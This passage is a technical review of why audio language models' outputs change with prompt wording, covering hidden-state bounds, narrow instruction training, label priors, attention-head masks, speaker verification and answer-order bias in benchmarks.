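The derivation assumes that the two hidden states are close, because a tangent approximates a curve poorly far from the point where they touch. Liu and Chu justify this assumption by saying that the prompts have the same meaning. They also consider only one next token, normally the correct answer.

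Liu and Chu tested 11 text models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and used a fifth dataset to check that the findings also apply to open-ended requests. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to stop the upper bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move equivalent prompts further apart, whereas an image classifier they trained moved pictures of the same class closer together.

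There are several problems with this conclusion:

- For the image classifier they scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the growth may simply reflect longer vectors in later layers.
- Hidden states 70 apart are not obviously close enough for the tangent approximation.
- The bounds at different layers all limit the same final difference. Where the approximation holds, the lowest bound is the one that counts, so a rise in later layers explains little.
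- A high upper bound permits a large change but does not cause one. When Liu and Chu took a digit as the next token instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher but the actual change in log probability was much smaller.

They also report that, within each model series, models with a higher average bound score higher on an existing sensitivity measure, which is based on how often a model answers a question correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another. Each series has only two or three models, so this is modest support.

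The paper's most direct test replaces one prompt's hidden state with that of its variant partway through the model, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. On one set of science questions, Qwen1.5-4B's log probability for the correct answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, or a factor of twelve in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73, the last of which is a factor of about two. The other models showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the hidden state carries the effect of the wording, but it does not test the tangent approximation. Almost any account would predict this result, because a later replacement leaves less of the original prompt's influence in place.

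In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. But some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others don't, and a letter is a much more natural next token after that word. The finding therefore shows a strong dependence on the template, but not that a comma would have a similar effect. The whole account so far comes from text models, though its mathematics would apply equally to the language model inside an audio system, where the hidden state also depends on the recording.

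### One early token in a long reply

A one-token label gives a new wording only one chance to change the reply, while a transcript gives it dozens. The probability of a whole reply is a product,

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

where x is the prompt together with the recording and T is the number of tokens. If a new wording had a 1 per cent chance of changing each token, independently of the rest, it would change 1 per cent of one-token replies and 63 per cent of 100-token replies.

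Each token depends on the earlier ones, because the model continues from whatever the software has already picked. If a reply opens with "The speaker" where the default reply opened with the first word of the recording, a sentence of commentary is likely to follow. A transcript should often recover from a single changed word, since the recording still constrains the next one. The recording constrains a free description less, so the description is less likely to recover.

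Each token these models generate depends on the earlier ones, but it is unclear how much of the measured sensitivity this explains. Liu and Chu leave replies of more than one token to future work. Two results look like the effect of a bad early token. SALMONN repeated itself after an instruction in capitals, and *AHAMask* reports that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 218 per cent when it received no instruction, which means at least 118 surplus words for every 100 in the correct transcript. Neither experiment isolates the first changed token, so for audio models this explanation is also a conjecture, though a plausible one.

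### Training on a few instructions

A model trained on only one wording of the transcription request may handle other wordings badly. In an extreme case, it may transcribe the audio regardless of the instruction. *Wav2Prompt* (2024) describes this failure as "task over-fitting", where a speech model can do only the tasks in its training data. Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *DirectSpeech2LLM*, call it prompt overfitting and show one way it arises.

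Researchers connected a speech encoder to Qwen3-4B, a text model whose weights they kept fixed, and trained the encoder on 960 hours of read English with a transcription instruction. Their method matches each audio frame to either a text token or a "blank", meaning no token. The method then averages all the blank frames into one vector and puts it at the start of the speech sequence. They tested the system on translation into German, which it had never been trained to do.

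| Position of the blank vector | Translation score (BLEU, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| At the start, as in training | 5.80 |
| At the end | 19.80 |
| Left out | 19.97 |
| None: the text model translates a written transcript | 19.88 |

The written instruction was the same in every row. Moving one vector restored translation, so the system had learned to associate that vector's position with transcription. Because the text model's weights never changed, the fault must have come from the speech vectors that the encoder had learned to produce. Another version, without the blank vector and with a more conventional output layer, scored only 1.30. The problem shrank considerably when Yadav and colleagues trained on transcription and German translation together.

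This is strong evidence from audio models that narrow training can make a written instruction ineffective. But the system failed on a new task, which is different from failing on a new phrasing of a familiar task. SALMONN, for example, was sensitive to wording even on tasks it had been trained on.

Evidence about unfamiliar phrasings is weaker for audio. In *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models*, MU-LLaMA, an older music model, had an F1 score of 0.450 when asked "Which instruments are used in this piece of music?" and 0.362 when asked "What instruments are playing in this song?" The researchers attribute the difference to narrow instruction training, but they did not test this by varying the training. They regard the newer models as less sensitive, but did not give them this test.

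The evidence from text models is firmer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which instruction-tuned models consistently did worse on valid phrasings that were absent from their training. It also cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, although any of the causes discussed here could produce such a gap. The decisive experiment for audio would be to train two copies of a model on the same recordings, one with a few instruction templates and one with many, and compare them on wordings absent from both training sets.

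### Labels with a head start

The prompt can favour a label before the recording has any influence. Suppose a model has to choose between "Male" and "Female". The gap between their scores then has two parts:

gap with the recording = gap without the recording + contribution of the recording

Suppose the prompt alone gives "Male" a lead of 1.5 over "Female", and a woman's voice reduces that lead by 1.0. The model still answers "Male", by a margin of 0.5. If another wording gives "Male" a lead of only 0.5, the model answers "Female" by the same margin, even though it has detected the same thing in the voice. Researchers call the prompt's contribution a text prior.

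*AHAMask* reports that adding "Male or Female" to the gender instruction led SALMONN to answer "Male" almost every time. The effect could come from the word "Male" or from its position at the front of the list. Testing "Female or Male" would help distinguish these explanations.

A more general check, used in the music study, is to give the model an unrelated recording and see whether its score falls. When Qwen2-Audio had to name the instruments in a piece without a list of options, its F1 score was 0.657 with the right recording and 0.309 with a random one. When the question listed the 13 possible instruments, the scores were 0.289 and 0.275, so the list had removed nearly all of the recording's influence. Qwen3-Omni, a later model, kept a wide gap between the two scores even with the list, so listing the options does not always have this effect.

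A prior can also dominate when the prompt lists no options. Audio-Flamingo 3 scored 0.869 at identifying a piece's time signature, whether it was given the right recording or a random one. Always answering 4/4, the most common time signature, would give the same score. The music study also cites an earlier finding that text models with no audio input could answer up to 56.4 per cent of the questions in MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test of music understanding.

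This explanation therefore has direct support in audio models, at least for option lists and for labels that are common in the data. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) summarises earlier text research that also found that the words chosen for the answers and the prior probabilities of labels affect predictions. *AzeroS* (2026) suggests why audio training might make the problem worse: a model trained on sets of recording, instruction and answer can learn which answers usually go with an instruction and ignore the recording. This is an argument about what such training encourages, and the random-recording check is a good way to test whether it holds for a particular model.

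### Selecting a task without words

*AHAMask* goes inside the model and asks whether a task needs a written instruction at all. Its method works on attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between positions in the sequence. SALMONN's language model has 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600 in all. Head j in layer i computes

Yᵢⱼ = softmax( (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ / √d ) XW_V

where X contains the vectors entering the layer, the W's are learned matrices belonging to that head, and d is the width of the head. The softmax turns the products into weights, which determine how much each position takes from the others. The layer normally adds up the outputs of its heads. The researchers gave every head a switch mᵢⱼ, which is either 1 or 0, so that the sum became

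Σⱼ mᵢⱼ Yᵢⱼ W_O

where W_O is one more learned matrix. A head with its switch at 0 contributes nothing, though information can still pass around the layer by another route.

To find a good set of switches, the researchers froze all of the model's original weights and gave it recordings with correct answers but no instruction. Training minimised the standard loss

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | recording, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, m)

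which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the correct answer. A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so each head also got an adjustable score. During training, the software added random noise to the score, put the result through a smooth S-shaped function and turned the head on if the output was at least 0.5. It then used the smooth function to work out how to adjust the score. Every head started on. After training, a head stayed on only if its score was zero or higher.

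The table gives SALMONN's results on three tasks. The random masks have as many heads on as the learned ones, but in shuffled positions.

| Condition | Word error rate, clean speech | Gender accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, all heads on | 2.10% | 96.79% | 69.70% |
| No instruction, all heads on | 12.00% | 0% | 0% |
| No instruction, random mask | 21.36% | 0% | 0% |
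| No instruction, learned mask | 2.10% | 98.05% | 70.02% |
| Heads on in the learned mask | 1,525 | 1,259 | 1,146 |

Speaker verification and translation also worked about as well with a mask as with an instruction. The random masks show that it matters which heads are off, not just how many. Another control used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-Audio, which have the same structure but different weights. On clean speech, the instruction-tuned version had a word error rate of about 3 per cent with its own mask and 157 per cent with the base version's mask. A mask therefore depends on the weights it was trained with.

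SALMONN needed only 75 of its 1,600 attention heads turned off for transcription and 49 for translation. It also transcribed fairly well with no heads turned off and no instruction, so transcription seems close to its default behaviour. Its error rate in that condition was 12 per cent, about the same as with the capitalised instruction, so capitals may have made the instruction almost useless. However, similar error rates can come from different errors.

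The number of heads in any one mask does not measure the difficulty of the task. The original training started with every head on and did not penalise unnecessary ones. When the researchers added a penalty for each active head, gender recognition reached 98.02 per cent with only 299 heads. Repeating the training from two other random starting points gave masks that differed substantially from the first but did equally well. The 230 heads common to all three masks reached 98.05 per cent on their own. Evidently, no single set of heads is necessary for the task.

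In one example, a woman cries and says "I know, I know", and the correct emotion label is "Sad". The researchers turned on SALMONN's heads in order of their learned scores for emotion recognition, again with no written instruction.

| Heads on | Output |
|---|---|
| 320 | Meaningless symbols |
| 847 | An empty string |
| 848 to 862 | "Happy" |
| 863 to 872 | "Neutral" |
| 873 to 1,429 | "Sad" |
| 1,430 to 1,579 | "Someone is crying." |
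| 1,580 | "I know." |
| 1,593 | "I know, I know." |

The output goes from nothing to emotion words, then to a description, and finally to a transcript. *AHAMask* interprets this as the gradual formation of a function. However, the printed answer changes abruptly. The 863rd head changes "Happy" to "Neutral", and the 873rd changes "Neutral" to "Sad". Gradual changes in the scores would produce these abrupt changes if the leading labels had similar scores, as in the margin example, but the researchers did not publish the scores. The results also come from a single recording.

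The experiment shows that the right pattern of active heads can select a task without a written instruction. SALMONN's weights must already contain the ability to recognise gender or emotion, because the mask only switches parts of the model off. On gender recognition with recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, accuracy was 50.73 per cent with a written instruction and 89.96 per cent with a mask trained on audiobooks, so the instruction had failed to bring out an ability that the model had.

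*AHAMask* trains its masks with no instruction present and does not compare the activity of the heads under good and bad wordings, so it does not show that a reworded instruction fails because it disturbs the heads in the mask. Since quite different masks can do the same task, an instruction might also work through heads that a particular mask leaves out. To test whether disturbing the mask's heads causes the failure, researchers could record the output of those heads under a wording that works, insert it while the model processes a wording that fails, and see whether the correct answer returns. They would need to repeat the test with an equal number of other heads for comparison.

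### From symptom to cause

Some of these checks need token scores or control over the start of the reply, which closed-model providers may not offer. All of them assume deterministic decoding.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts look identical on screen but get different answers every time | Invisible characters or different spacing | Compare the token numbers of the two prompts, delete the stray characters and run the prompt again |
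| A few clips switch between two labels while accuracy hardly changes | Narrow margins | Look at the score gaps under the default prompt; the clips that switched should have the smallest gaps |
| Two long replies agree at first and then diverge for good | One early changed token | Under the new prompt, supply the default reply up to and including the first word that differed; the rest should now match |
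| The model transcribes whatever the instruction asks for | Training that tied speech to one task | Remove the instruction; if the reply stays the same, the instruction was having no effect |
| The developer's wording works but ordinary paraphrases fail | Training on few phrasings | Try several new paraphrases of similar length with the same format request; if the training templates are public, wordings close to them should do better |
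| One label takes over when the prompt lists the options | A text prior | Reverse the list to see whether position matters, then use unrelated recordings; if the label persists, the sound is not deciding the answer |

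## Speaker identification and verification

Most tests that ask about speakers allow only two answers: "yes" or "no", or "male" or "female". A model that always gives the same answer can get half the questions right without using the recordings. This makes low scores hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to tell the voices apart or may have responded badly to the prompt.

Speaker identification means picking the speaker from a known set of people, such as five colleagues, whereas verification means deciding whether two recordings are of the same person. Recognising a speaker's gender is much easier than either, because a model can do it perfectly and still be unable to tell two women apart.

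### Voice vectors and questions

Dedicated speaker systems take no prompt. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used one, turns each recording into a vector that represents the voice. Software then compares two such vectors, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If the cosine similarity between the vectors of two recordings is above a chosen threshold, the system reports a match. For identification, it can compare a new voice with the stored vector of each known person and pick the closest. The system takes no instruction that could be rephrased, and swapping the two recordings leaves the score unchanged.

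To verify a speaker, an audio language model needs a question and both recordings in its input. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried four arrangements in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* They supplied the recordings separately and asked whether the speakers were the same or different. They also joined the recordings into one clip, with or without a second of silence in between, and asked how many speakers it contained. In the fourth arrangement, they overlaid the two voices, and all three models performed close to chance.

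Researchers usually score verification by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-speaker pairs a system accepts equals the share of same-speaker pairs it rejects. Guessing gives 50 per cent. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. On the collection's original list of test pairs, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 0.89 per cent, while six general audio models ranged from 22.62 per cent (GPT-4o's audio version) to 45.13 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash).

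These six models had to output a confidence score from 0 to 100, and none used more than 16 different values, so the coarse scores may account for some of the gap. GPT-4o's error rate rose to 38.91 per cent on a harder list of same-gender pairs, probably because it had relied on gender for many of the easier pairs.

### Verification with and without a good instruction

*AHAMask* joined each pair of VoxCeleb1 recordings with 0.1 seconds of silence between them and asked SALMONN, "Is only one person speaking in the audio?" SALMONN answered correctly for 93.49 per cent of pairs, and rewording the question changed its accuracy fairly little.

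The table compares SALMONN with two versions of Qwen2-Audio. The learned mask turns off selected attention heads and replaces the written instruction.

| Model | Written instruction | No instruction | Learned mask, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 93.49% | 0.00% | 93.24% |
| Qwen2-Audio, instruction-tuned | 79.02% | 0.00% | 82.34% |
| Qwen2-Audio, base | 49.24% | 0.00% | 85.75% |

In *TS-SP*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the instruction-tuned Qwen2-Audio on the same list. The model scored "Yes" higher than "No" for every pair and was 50.00 per cent accurate, so half the pairs must have the same speaker. Answering "Yes" every time would therefore score slightly higher than the 49.24 per cent. The zeros in the table can't come from wrong guesses, so without an instruction the models must have output something other than "Yes" or "No".

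*AHAMask* does not break down the base model's score of 49.24 per cent. The model could be answering "Yes" almost every time, guessing, or giving unusable replies to 42 per cent of pairs and getting 85 per cent of the rest right. It scores 85.75 per cent with a mask, which shows that the weights contain a good deal of ability that the instruction did not bring out. The researchers found the mask by training on labelled pairs, so a better phrasing might not raise the score as much.

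Li, Liang and colleagues looked at the scores behind the answers:

s = z(Yes) − z(No)

Here z is the model's score for each word, and the model answers "Yes" when s is above zero. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2-Audio, s was above zero for every pair but tended to be higher when both recordings had the same speaker. Its equal error rate was 33.39 per cent, so a better threshold would have raised its accuracy from 50 to about 67 per cent with the same model and prompt.

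The same model scored 79.02 per cent in *AHAMask*, with a prompt about whether only one person was speaking. The wording can't account for all of the 29-point difference, because Li, Liang and colleagues also put a longer silence between the recordings, cut each one to its first six seconds and scored the answers differently.

Ren and colleagues got a similar result with Step-Audio 2 on balanced pairs from CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection. When they supplied the recordings separately and asked whether the speakers were the same or different, accuracy was exactly 50.00 per cent in all five conditions, probably because the model always gave the same answer. When they joined the recordings and asked how many speakers there were, accuracy was between 53.3 and 73.2 per cent. The first result therefore understated the model's ability, but they changed both the question and how they supplied the recordings,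 so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

Untuned Qwen2.5-Omni was right on 66.77 per cent of the VoxCeleb1 pairs in *TS-SP*, with an equal error rate of 32.03 per cent. Its threshold was already about right, so its accuracy was low because its scores separated the speakers poorly with that prompt.

Li, Liang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni for verification with one prompt and tested it with that prompt and five others. The share of "same speaker" answers below is calculated from their published accuracies, given that half the pairs have the same speaker.

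| Prompt | Equal error rate | "Same speaker" answers | Accuracy on different-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt, Yes or No | 4.37% | 51.8% | 93.82% |
| Reworded, Yes or No | 4.33% | 51.9% | 93.66% |
| Statement, True or False | 4.39% | 51.4% | 94.33% |
| Answer 1 or 2 | 4.79% | 54.1% | 90.44% |
| Same or Different | 4.31% | 50.6% | 95.16% |
| Chinese question and answers | 4.50% | 60.0% | 79.88% |

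Only the second row isolates a change of wording, and that change made almost no difference. The Chinese prompt separated the speakers nearly as well as the training prompt but moved the scores towards "same speaker". With it, a voice lock that used the model's plain answers would have accepted 20 per cent of impostors instead of 6 per cent. Resetting the threshold for each prompt would remove most of this difference. An untuned model may be less stable.

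### Gender recognition

In *AHAMask*, SALMONN identified the speaker's gender correctly in 96.79 per cent of a set of audiobook clips when given the instruction "Recognize the speaker's gender, in one word:". Peng and colleagues used the same clips but added "Male or Female:" to the instruction, and SALMONN's accuracy was 47.10 per cent. That fits the almost constant "Male" answers in *AHAMask* with the same addition. Unlike a list of emotions, this list excludes almost no answers, so adding it barely changes the instruction's meaning, yet it seems to have halved SALMONN's accuracy.

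All seven of Peng and colleagues' prompts contain "Male or Female". The table gives compliance-aware accuracy, except in the last column.

| Prompt | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni, valid replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 89.12% | 47.10% | 51.87% | 75% |
| Full stop for colon | 88.85% | 47.02% | 56.98% | 76% |
| Short paraphrase | 88.28% | 76.53% | 49.58% | 64% |
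| Medium paraphrase | 88.78% | 47.18% | 40.50% | 74% |
| Long paraphrase | 91.03% | 48.32% | 11.37% | 80% |
| Lower case | 89.05% | 47.29% | 55.53% | 76% |
| Capitals | 89.43% | 47.56% | 2.10% | 71% |

Qwen2-Audio's accuracy varied by less than three points across prompts, while Qwen2.5-Omni's varied by 55 points, mostly because its share of valid replies changed. With the long paraphrase, only 14 per cent of its replies were valid, but about four in five of those were correct.

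*SpeakerLLM* (Nam, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also gave Qwen2.5-Omni a list of answer options and found it 99.8 per cent accurate on gender in VoxCeleb1. Its recordings and prompts differed from those behind the table, but clean audiobook speech is unlikely to be so much harder than VoxCeleb1's YouTube interviews, so the low scores in the table probably come from the prompts. Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 also scored above 99 per cent with listed options, so the effect of a list on SALMONN is not typical of audio models.

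The same three models scored only 54.0 to 65.2 per cent on speaker verification in Nam and colleagues' test, so good gender recognition does not mean that a model can verify who is speaking.

### Naming a speaker, and refusing to

None of these wording tests requires a model to pick a person from a known set, so they don't show whether identification is sensitive to wording. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* (2025) comes closer with the question "Was this speaker present in the following conversation?", but the model only has to decide whether a voice is present and doesn't have to identify the speaker. It also receives voice vectors from ECAPA-TDNN instead of recordings.

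An identification prompt also has more parts that could affect the answer, such as the candidates' names and their order. If only one name on the list is a woman's, a model could match it to a woman's voice without recognising the speaker.

A model may also decline to identify a speaker or state their gender because its developer trained it to decline, even if it is able to answer. *ISA-Bench* treats GPT-4o-Audio as a model that does not identify gender, yet Thebaud and colleagues found that a GPT-4o audio model stated a gender in 99.42 per cent of its replies and was right in 97.32 per cent of those cases. Their prompt asked whether two speakers were the same person and mentioned gender as one of several characteristics to consider. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the results suggest that whether a model declines can depend on how the topic comes up in the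 prompt.

A tester should count refusals separately from other invalid replies. Thebaud and colleagues dropped every reply without a usable score, including 76.23 per cent of Audio Flamingo 3's replies, but did not report how many of the dropped replies were refusals.

### How to test a speaker question

A good test set has equal numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, and in many of the different-speaker pairs both speakers share a gender. A few easy controls also help, such as the same recording twice or a man paired with a woman. A model that fails these may not be responding to the question at all. Extra text in the prompt can cause such failures. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a voice stays the same through a dialogue, found that they missed even obvious changes of gender when the prompt included the other speakers' words as text.

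**Count the "yes" answers.** Let A be the accuracy on a balanced set and Y the share of "yes" answers. If every reply is valid,

accuracy on same-speaker pairs = A + Y − 0.5
accuracy on different-speaker pairs = A − Y + 0.5

On a test with equal numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, a model that has 70 per cent accuracy and outputs "yes" 75 per cent of the time is right on 95 per cent of the same-speaker pairs but only 45 per cent of the different-speaker pairs.

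Accuracy is even less informative on an unbalanced set. In Li, Liang and colleagues' sample from CN-Celeb, 99.49 per cent of pairs had different speakers, so a model that always answered "No" would have been 99.49 per cent accurate. Training Qwen2.5-Omni on VoxCeleb cut its equal error rate on this sample from 31.93 to 16.74 per cent. But its accuracy fell from 89.72 to 34.89 per cent because it now answered "Yes" to most different-speaker pairs.

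**Reverse the question.** Ask "Are these the same speaker?" and, in a separate run, "Are these different speakers?" The correct answer changes, so a model that answers "yes" to both is contradicting itself. With access to the scores, a tester can estimate how much of the answer comes from the voices. Suppose the prompt adds a fixed amount b to the lead of "Yes" over "No", and the voices add c when the question is about the same speaker and subtract c when it is about different speakers. The two leads are then

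s₁ = b + c
s₂ = b − c

so b = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and c = (s₁ − s₂)/2. If the leads are 3 and 1, for example, b is 2 and c is 1. The voices point to the same speaker, but the model answers "Yes" to both questions because b is larger. The calculation assumes that both questions favour "Yes" equally, so it is worth trying several phrasings of each.

The order of two recordings doesn't affect whether they come from the same speaker, but a language model processes its input as a sequence and may give different answers when the recordings are swapped. Evaluators can test for this by running every pair in both orders and reporting the accuracy in each order and the share of pairs on which the answer changes.

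## Speech and audio classification

Some classification tasks have two possible answers, such as whether two speakers are the same person, but others often have more, such as eight music genres or thirteen instruments. The prompt writer must decide whether to list the answers, in what order and in what words. These choices can change a model's score much more than rewording the question does. They can also change many individual answers without changing the score.

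### Three ways to ask for a class

An open question, such as "What genre does this piece of music fall under?", contains only the request. The model can reply in any words, so a further step has to match a reply such as "pop/soft rock" to a class. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* uses a text model, GPT-4.1-mini, for this step. Using a Gemini model instead typically changed the scores by less than 0.02.

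A label list adds the permitted classes, their exact names and an order to the prompt, and usually stays the same for every recording. In their 2026 test of recognising activities from sound, Olvera and colleagues used 15 templates for questions that included a label list, with phrases like "Pick one label from" and "Your options are", so that the results would not depend on a single wording.

In multiple-choice questions, each recording has its own set of lettered options, usually A to D, with one correct answer and several wrong ones, called distractors. The prompt therefore also includes the letters, the wording of the distractors and the position of the correct answer, which varies from question to question.

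Models don't always pick one option when a prompt asks them to choose between two. In the music study, four older models had to pick between two composers or two genres, and their F1 scores were between 0.54 and 0.61. The researchers call this slightly better than a coin flip, which would score 0.5. A model that always named both options would score 0.67, higher than any of the four, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. Recall was above precision in every case, so the models evidently named both options some of the time.

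### When the correct answer moves

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions from the recording and picks A for the other 40. Its score then depends on how many of those 40 questions have the correct answer listed as A.

| Position of the correct answers | Right from the recording | Right by luck | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in A | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| 38.3% in A | 60 | 15.3 | 75.3% |
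| A quarter in each position | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| All in D | 60 | 0 | 60% |

The second row matches the answer key of MMAU, a widely used set of questions about speech, music and other sounds. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in 933 of its questions, the correct answer was in position A 38.3 per cent of the time and in D only 12.6 per cent. A second model that recognised just as much but picked D when unsure would score 65 per cent on this key, ten points below the first model.

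Lin and colleagues tested six models for such preferences: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-4-Multimodal, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and two of Voxtral. Their questions came from MMAU, MMAR (which adds mixtures of speech, music and other sounds) and MMLU, a text-based test of general knowledge. They also made spoken versions of all three. They put every correct answer in position A, then in B, C and D in turn, shuffling the wrong answers each time and keeping the temperature at 0.

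The position of the correct answer affected the accuracy of all six models. The largest change was nearly 24 percentage points, for Phi-4-Multimodal, while Gemini and the two Qwen models changed by about 5 points. Each figure is the difference between a model's accuracy with all the correct answers in one position and its accuracy with the original order. The gap between a model's best and worst positions can therefore be larger than these figures.

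The models favoured different answer positions. Phi-4-Multimodal often favoured A and avoided D, while Gemini generally preferred D. The smaller Voxtral model avoided D in written questions but preferred it in spoken ones. Test designers therefore can't correct for the bias by putting every correct answer in the same position.

Removing the letters did not consistently reduce the bias either, and it lowered the accuracy of all four models that Lin and colleagues tried it on, by up to 10 points on MMAU and by 9 to 17 points on the spoken version. They also compared two audio models with related text models. The larger Voxtral model had much the same preferences as its text counterpart, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's differed, so audio training can apparently either preserve or change a model's preferences.

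These effects can change model rankings. On MMAU, Gemini beat Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 74.17 to 73.96 per cent, a lead of two questions out of 933. Lin and colleagues then asked each question with its answer options in all 24 possible orders and took each model's most common answer. This put Qwen ahead by 78.03 to 75.67 per cent. On MMAR, the same procedure put the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ahead of the 7-billion one, but only by about four questions out of 815, which could easily be chance. The procedure raised every model's accuracy on MMAU, MMAR and their spoken versions by 1.5 to 8.4 percentage points, but required 24 times as much computation.

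In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models spoken multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in English, Chinese and Korean, with the options in their original or reversed order. Reversing the options lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 0.5 to 6.75 points in all 14 combinations of accent and voice. Across the models, option order affected the answers more than the speaker's accent or gender did.

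The study is not fully independent of the first, because two researchers worked on both. Another possible explanation for the consistent advantage of the original order is that the models were trained on some of the questions in that order, since the questions come from a public benchmark.

### Rewording the question and the options

Li and colleagues point out that audio benchmarks have mostly tested whether models follow instructions, and largely not whether performance holds up when the wording changes. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) tested this on four open models, using 1,000 questions each from MMAU and MMAR and 5,000 from MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding.

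The researchers kept the recordings the same and tried all 24 orders of the answer options. Separately, they tried seven versions each of the question, the correct answer and the distractors, consisting of the original and six paraphrases by two text models. All 620 paraphrases checked by hand had kept the original meaning. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on MMAU, in per cent.

| Model | Option order | Question reworded | Correct answer reworded | Distractors reworded |
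|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 57.3–63.0 | 61.6–63.0 | 63.0–78.2 | 27.1–63.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.4–74.0 | 71.7–74.1 | 72.7–85.5 | 46.4–73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 65.3–70.6 | 65.5–67.6 | 59.1–68.5 | 52.0–66.0 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 58.9–71.1 | 67.6–71.1 | 69.1–86.0 | 42.1–71.1 |

Rewording the question changed accuracy by less than five points for every model on all three benchmarks, while rewording the answer options had a much larger effect. Accuracy usually rose when the correct answer was reworded and fell when the distractors were. The models seemed to favor reworded options whether or not they were correct.

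López and colleagues suspect that the models prefer longer options, because their paraphrases averaged 6.1 words, compared with 4.3 in the originals. The longest option was correct in 45.05 per cent of questions, but Audio Flamingo 2 picked it 52.38 per cent of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio picked it about half the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni picked it 42.51 per cent of the time.

These totals include many correct answers, so a better measure of bias is how often each model picked the longest option when that option was wrong. The published rates imply that this happened about 37 per cent of the time for Audio Flamingo 2, 28 to 29 per cent for Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, and 16 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni. A model with 60 per cent accuracy and no preference among the wrong options would pick it about 13 per cent of the time. The first three models therefore seem to prefer longer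 options, but the evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weak.

The result may reflect style as well as length. Each version reworded either the correct answer or the distractors, so the edited options differed in style from the rest. Paraphrases with the same number of words as the originals would help separate the two effects.

Testing every combination of 24 orders and seven versions of each text would take 24 × 7³ = 8,232 runs. López and colleagues propose a cheaper protocol with seven runs, one of which is the original test. In each of the others, every question has a 50 per cent chance of each of four changes: a new order, a reworded question, a reworded correct answer and reworded distractors. A question therefore escapes all four with a probability of 1/16. They score the result by the correctness rate,

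CoR = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₘ)

where n is the number of questions, m is the number of versions, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers question i correctly in version j and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the whole product zero, so a question counts only if the model gets it right every time.

Models can rank differently by correctness rate than by average accuracy. In the mixed test on MMAU, Kimi-Audio had a higher average accuracy than Qwen2.5-Omni (64.6 per cent against 63.4) but a lower correctness rate (0.32 against 0.35). Audio Flamingo 3 was first on both measures, with 69.7 per cent and 0.45.

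The correctness rate suits someone who needs dependable answers, but it falls as the number of versions grows. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each version right, the rate would be 0.48 with seven versions and 0.08 with 24. Rates are therefore comparable only when they come from equal numbers of versions. The mixed test also can't show which change caused a failure, so a developer who wants to fix a prompt still needs to test the changes separately.

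### How steady accuracy can hide unstable answers

Kimi-Audio's accuracy depended heavily on option order on MMAU and seemed much steadier on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy over 24 orders | Same answer under two orders | Right under all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 58.9–71.1% | 69% | 33% |
| MMAR | 53.2–56.7% | 65% | 25% |
| MMSU | 57.5–59.8% | 64% | 27% |

The second column shows that its answers were no more stable on MMAR and MMSU than on MMAU. The uneven spread of MMAU's correct answers across positions probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. A reordering that sends every first option to the end moves a large share of MMAU's correct answers from A to D. In MMAR, each position holds between 22.9 and 25.9 per cent of the correct answers, so a reordering helps the model on some questions and hurts it on about as many others.

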